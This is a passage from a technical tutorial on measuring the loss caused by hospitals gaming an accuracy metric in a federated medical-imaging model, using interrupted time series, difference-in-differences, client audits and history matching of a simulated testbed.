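| 0.58, because new scanners arrived in March | 0.01 | 0.03 |

With the new scanners, the supposed lower bound is three times the true loss. Undetected gaming in the earlier months is a smaller problem because it makes the baseline too low. The estimated loss is then also too low, so it is still a valid lower bound.

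The way the coordinator finds episodes can also inflate the estimate. Suppose accuracy on rare diagnoses varies by chance from month to month, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and gaming lowers its average from 0.60 to 0.58. If the coordinator investigates only when accuracy falls below 0.56, it finds only the gaming months in which chance lowered accuracy further. Average accuracy in those months is about 0.55, so the loss estimated from the logs is 0.05, when the true loss is 0.02. Episodes found through random audits or staff tips don't have this bias.

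If the coordinator has saved its models, it can score February's and April's on the same new set of scans, which removes the effect of differences between the two months' test scans. The comparison doesn't remove the effect of changes in the training data, so the new scanners could still account for part of the drop.

If the three hospitals stopped because an audit caught them, we may learn little from the episode about the loss at equilibrium. Kim and colleagues use the largest metric gain on record as a lower bound on the manipulability index, but that index covers deviation by only one client, so the three hospitals' joint gain doesn't bound it.

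### Rule changes as natural experiments

When the coordinator changes a rule on a known date, the logs before and after that date give another estimate. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain how to separate the effect of such a change from a trend that was already under way. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020), in their *Corrigendum to* that tutorial, give the regression equation as

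$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 (T - T_0) X_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the outcome, $T$ is the time, $T_0$ is when the new rule begins, and $X_t$ is 0 before $T_0$ and 1 after it. The coefficient $\beta_0$ is the starting level, $\beta_1$ is the trend before $T_0$, $\beta_2$ is the jump at $T_0$, and $\beta_3$ is the change in slope.

Suppose the coordinator adds a private test of rare diagnoses in month 13, and the regression on two years of invented monthly data gives 0.560, 0.002, 0.020 and 0.001 for the four coefficients. Average accuracy on rare diagnoses rose from 0.573 in the first year to 0.623 in the second. The existing trend accounts for 0.024 of that 0.050 increase, which leaves an average effect of about 0.026.

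This assumes that the old trend would have continued in a straight line. Accuracy usually rises quickly early in training and then levels off. If it does, the projection is too high and the estimated effect too low. The months, like the rounds of a simulated run, are also not independent. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies*, which deals with ambulance care, says that the analysis usually needs an adjustment for this. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5, twelve months estimate an average only about as precisely as four or five independent months would.

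Lopez Bernal and colleagues say it is essential to propose the shape of the effect in advance. A coordinator who looks at the data first can try a jump, a gradual rise and a delayed rise, and will often find one that fits. With a testbed, the coordinator can predict the shape before the rule changes. If the simulated hospitals take three months to respond, the coordinator should look for a gradual rise over three months.

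A single series can't separate the new rule from anything else that happened in the same month. Coordinators also tend to tighten rules after a bad spell, when accuracy would probably have recovered anyway. *The Federal Reserve's Response to the Global Financial Crisis* (2023) passes on the advice to draw causal conclusions from such natural experiments only with a control series. In a *difference-in-differences* comparison, the control is a group that didn't get the new rule. Suppose a second federation, which trains its own model for similar hospitals, kept its old rules:

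| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation with the private test | 0.573 | 0.623 | +0.050 |
| Federation with the old rules | 0.580 | 0.602 | +0.022 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +0.028 |

This comparison assumes that both federations would have improved by the same amount without the private test. The coordinator can check whether they moved in parallel during the first year, though that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020) warns that the choice of scale also matters. If errors fall by a tenth in both federations, accuracy might rise from 0.60 to 0.64 in one and from 0.80 to 0.82 in the other. The coordinator would then estimate an effect of 0.02 that has nothing to do with the rules.

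If the assumption holds, second-year accuracy would have been 0.595 without the private test. Honest accuracy was presumably at least 0.623, the level the federation reached with the test. The Price of Gaming under the old rules was therefore at least 0.028/0.623, or 4.5%. This estimate requires that the private test raised accuracy only by reducing gaming. If the test also attracted a new hospital with many rare scans, part of the gain came from those scans.

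*Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) describes a design with a second control group, which can remove a disturbance that affects only one federation. Common diagnoses could serve as this control because a better scanner would probably improve accuracy on both common and rare diagnoses, but hospitals that stop gaming may get worse at common ones. If accuracy on common diagnoses falls by 0.01 for that reason, subtracting the change overstates the benefit to rare ones by 0.01.

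### Comparing hospitals within one federation

Few coordinators have a second federation to compare with. Applying the private test to five of ten hospitals and using the other five as the control can bias the comparison, because all ten share one model. If the five hospitals under the new rule stop dropping their rare scans, the model improves for the control hospitals too.

*Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) shows that in such a case, under a modified assumption about parallel trends, the comparison measures the total effect on the treated group minus the indirect effect on the control group. If the new rule raises accuracy on rare diagnoses by 0.05 at the hospitals that have it and by 0.04 at the others, the comparison gives only 0.01, and it would give zero if both groups' patients benefited equally.

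The estimated effect can also have the wrong sign. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) cites earlier work in which ignoring spillovers could make an intervention look beneficial when it harmed both groups. Suppose the private test shifts grant money towards the five hospitals that take it, and the other five respond by withholding more of their rare scans. Accuracy might then fall by 0.01 for patients at the first five and by 0.03 at the rest, which would appear in the comparison as a gain of 0.02. The split is better for measuring hospitals' behavior, such as how many rare scans they withhold, although the test can also change behavior at the other five if the hospitals compete for the same grant.

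### When the records themselves change

Medicare, the American health programme for older people, gives hospitals a financial reason to reduce readmissions within 30 days. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* first counted only inpatient stays and found that readmissions for the targeted conditions fell by 0.35 percentage points relative to other conditions. But hospitals can keep a returning patient under observation instead of admitting them, and observation stays for the targeted conditions had doubled. Including these stays halved the apparent relative reduction, which was no longer statistically significant.

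A change to Medicare claims had a similar effect. From 2011, hospitals could list up to 25 secondary diagnoses on a claim instead of 10. This made patients look sicker on paper, which lowered risk-adjusted readmission rates. According to *Readmissions and costs among younger and older adults for targeted conditions*, accounting for this change shrinks the decline in risk-adjusted readmissions for targeted conditions by 48%.

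Neither result proves that hospitals set out to game the measure, but a federation's records are open to the same problem. If hospitals start labeling difficult rare scans "inconclusive", those scans drop out of the private test, and accuracy on rare diagnoses rises even though the model has not improved. The coordinator should therefore track both the accuracy in each category and the number of scans each hospital puts there.

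### Audits of some clients

Audits can measure welfare more directly, but they cost money. Auricchio, Clough and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Game Theory Reward Model for Federated Learning with Probabilistic Verification* that a client can prove it trained honestly, but that the proof is expensive to produce. A coordinator will usually audit only some clients.

Kim and colleagues tested what this does to the estimated Price of Gaming. They ran their Fashion-MNIST federation under six gaming profiles and took as the true welfare the average tail accuracy on held-out data from all the clients. They then drew clients at random, estimated welfare from those clients alone, and repeated the draw many times. An estimated price above 5% counted as an alarm. The last column below is a separate calculation, which assumes that the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true price:

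| Clients audited | Rank correlation with true prices | Spread of estimates | False alarms among six profiles | Chance that one audit puts a true price of 4% above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.771 | 0.0222 | 1 | 33% |
| 25% | 0.943 | 0.0106 | 1 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.771 | 0.0060 | 1 | 5% |

No audit size missed a profile whose true price was above the threshold. Kim and colleagues note that the ranking was most consistent at 25%, but six profiles are too few to compare audit sizes this way. For six items, the rank correlation is

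$$1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{35}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. Swapping two neighbours gives $1 - 2/35$, or 0.943, and swapping two profiles that are two places apart gives $1 - 8/35$, or 0.771. So the apparent advantage of auditing 25% could come down to which pair of profiles changed places. Even a random ordering would reach 0.771 or more about 5% of the time.

The spread is more informative. When 10% of the clients are audited, it is more than half the size of the 4% loss in the original experiment, so an audit of a federation with that loss would typically give anything from about zero to 8% (two standard deviations either way). Auditing a quarter of the clients narrows the range to about 2–6%, and auditing half narrows it to 3–5%. The numbers of false alarms are equal, so they don't show this difference. Kim and colleagues drew many audits for each profile but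 report whole numbers out of six, so the counts probably come from averages over the draws, whereas a coordinator gets only one draw.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a coordinator can use their estimators as monitoring signals to act on, under stated assumptions about what it can observe. Their test supports a narrower claim. It compares a sample of clients with all the clients, so an audit of every client would match the "true" welfare by definition. It also uses an honest run as the baseline, and a coordinator with only logs doesn't have one.

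Clients also supply the held-out data, so a client that supplies unusually easy scans would distort an audit just as it distorts a private test. Suppose accuracy on rare diagnoses has fallen from 0.60 to 0.57, but the three gaming hospitals out of ten hold out only easy scans, on which the model scores 0.65. An audit of all ten hospitals would then give an average accuracy of 0.594 and a Price of Gaming of 1%, when the true value is 5%. Auditing more hospitals would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The auditor should instead pick the held-out scans at random from each hospital's archive, before the hospital decides what to train on.

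### When the testbed and the logs disagree

Some disagreement is normal. *The importance of uncertainty quantification in model reproducibility* describes *model discrepancy*, the error that remains even when a simulator runs at its best settings. *History matching*, a method for comparing simulators with observations, allows for it. *Uncertainty quantification of dynamic earthquake rupture simulations* gives the measure of implausibility as

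$$I(x) = \frac{|z - m(x)|}{\sqrt{\sigma_z^2 + V(x) + \sigma_d^2}}$$

Here $z$ is the observed value, $m(x)$ is the prediction at settings $x$, $\sigma_z$ is the uncertainty in the observation, $V(x)$ is the variance of the prediction, and $\sigma_d$ is the model discrepancy. Suppose the testbed predicted that the private test would raise accuracy by 0.005, with a standard deviation of 0.003, and the logs showed a rise of 0.028, with a standard error of 0.006. With no discrepancy, the prediction is 3.4 standard deviations from the observation. With a discrepancy of 0.010, it is 1.9 standard deviations away. If the coordinator rejects anything beyond three, the size of the discrepancy determines whether this prediction is rejected, so the coordinator has to set it before looking at the logs. A low implausibility may also just mean that the logs are too noisy to show that a prediction is wrong.

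Adjusting the testbed until it gives 0.028 finds one setting that matches, but there may be others. *Bayesian emulation and history matching of JUNE*, which applies history matching to an epidemic simulator, stresses the need to find all the settings that match, because a single good fit isn't adequate for making predictions. Suppose the original testbed had 10% of hospitals each dropping half their rare scans. The new figure might fit 30% of hospitals dropping 90% of them, 60% dropping 45%, or 90% dropping 30%. These cases call for different rules, since an audit that detects only large omissions would catch the hospitals in the 30% case and miss those in the other two. *History matching of a complex epidemiological model of human immunodeficiency virus transmission* describes how investigators discard implausible settings in successive waves. Here, random audits that find about three in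 ten hospitals gaming the metric would leave only the 30% case.

A sensible order for the revision is:

1. Score the saved models on one fixed set of scans, to check that the disagreement isn't due to a change in the records or the test.
2. Compare the testbed's all-honest run with months in which random audits found no gaming. If these differ, correct the data, the model or the averaging rule before changing anything about gaming.
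3. Revise the gaming share and the amount of data each gaming client drops, using audits where possible. These are the first behavioural assumptions to change because the investigator chose them, often with no evidence.
4. If the disagreement remains, use its pattern to choose the next assumption. A larger welfare loss with the expected metric gain suggests that the gaming hospitals hold more of the rare scans than the testbed assumed. A smaller metric gain with the expected loss suggests that they know less about the public test. Unexpected departures mean that the testbed has to let hospitals leave.
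5. Write down the revised testbed's prediction for the next rule change before it takes effect.

The coordinator should discard the estimate if no plausible settings match the logs, or if all the plausible settings that match them contradict the audits, for example by requiring 90% of hospitals to game the metric when random audits find that 10% do. The coordinator should also discard a revised testbed if its predictions for the next rule change are badly wrong, because with enough adjustable settings it could have matched the earlier logs by chance.
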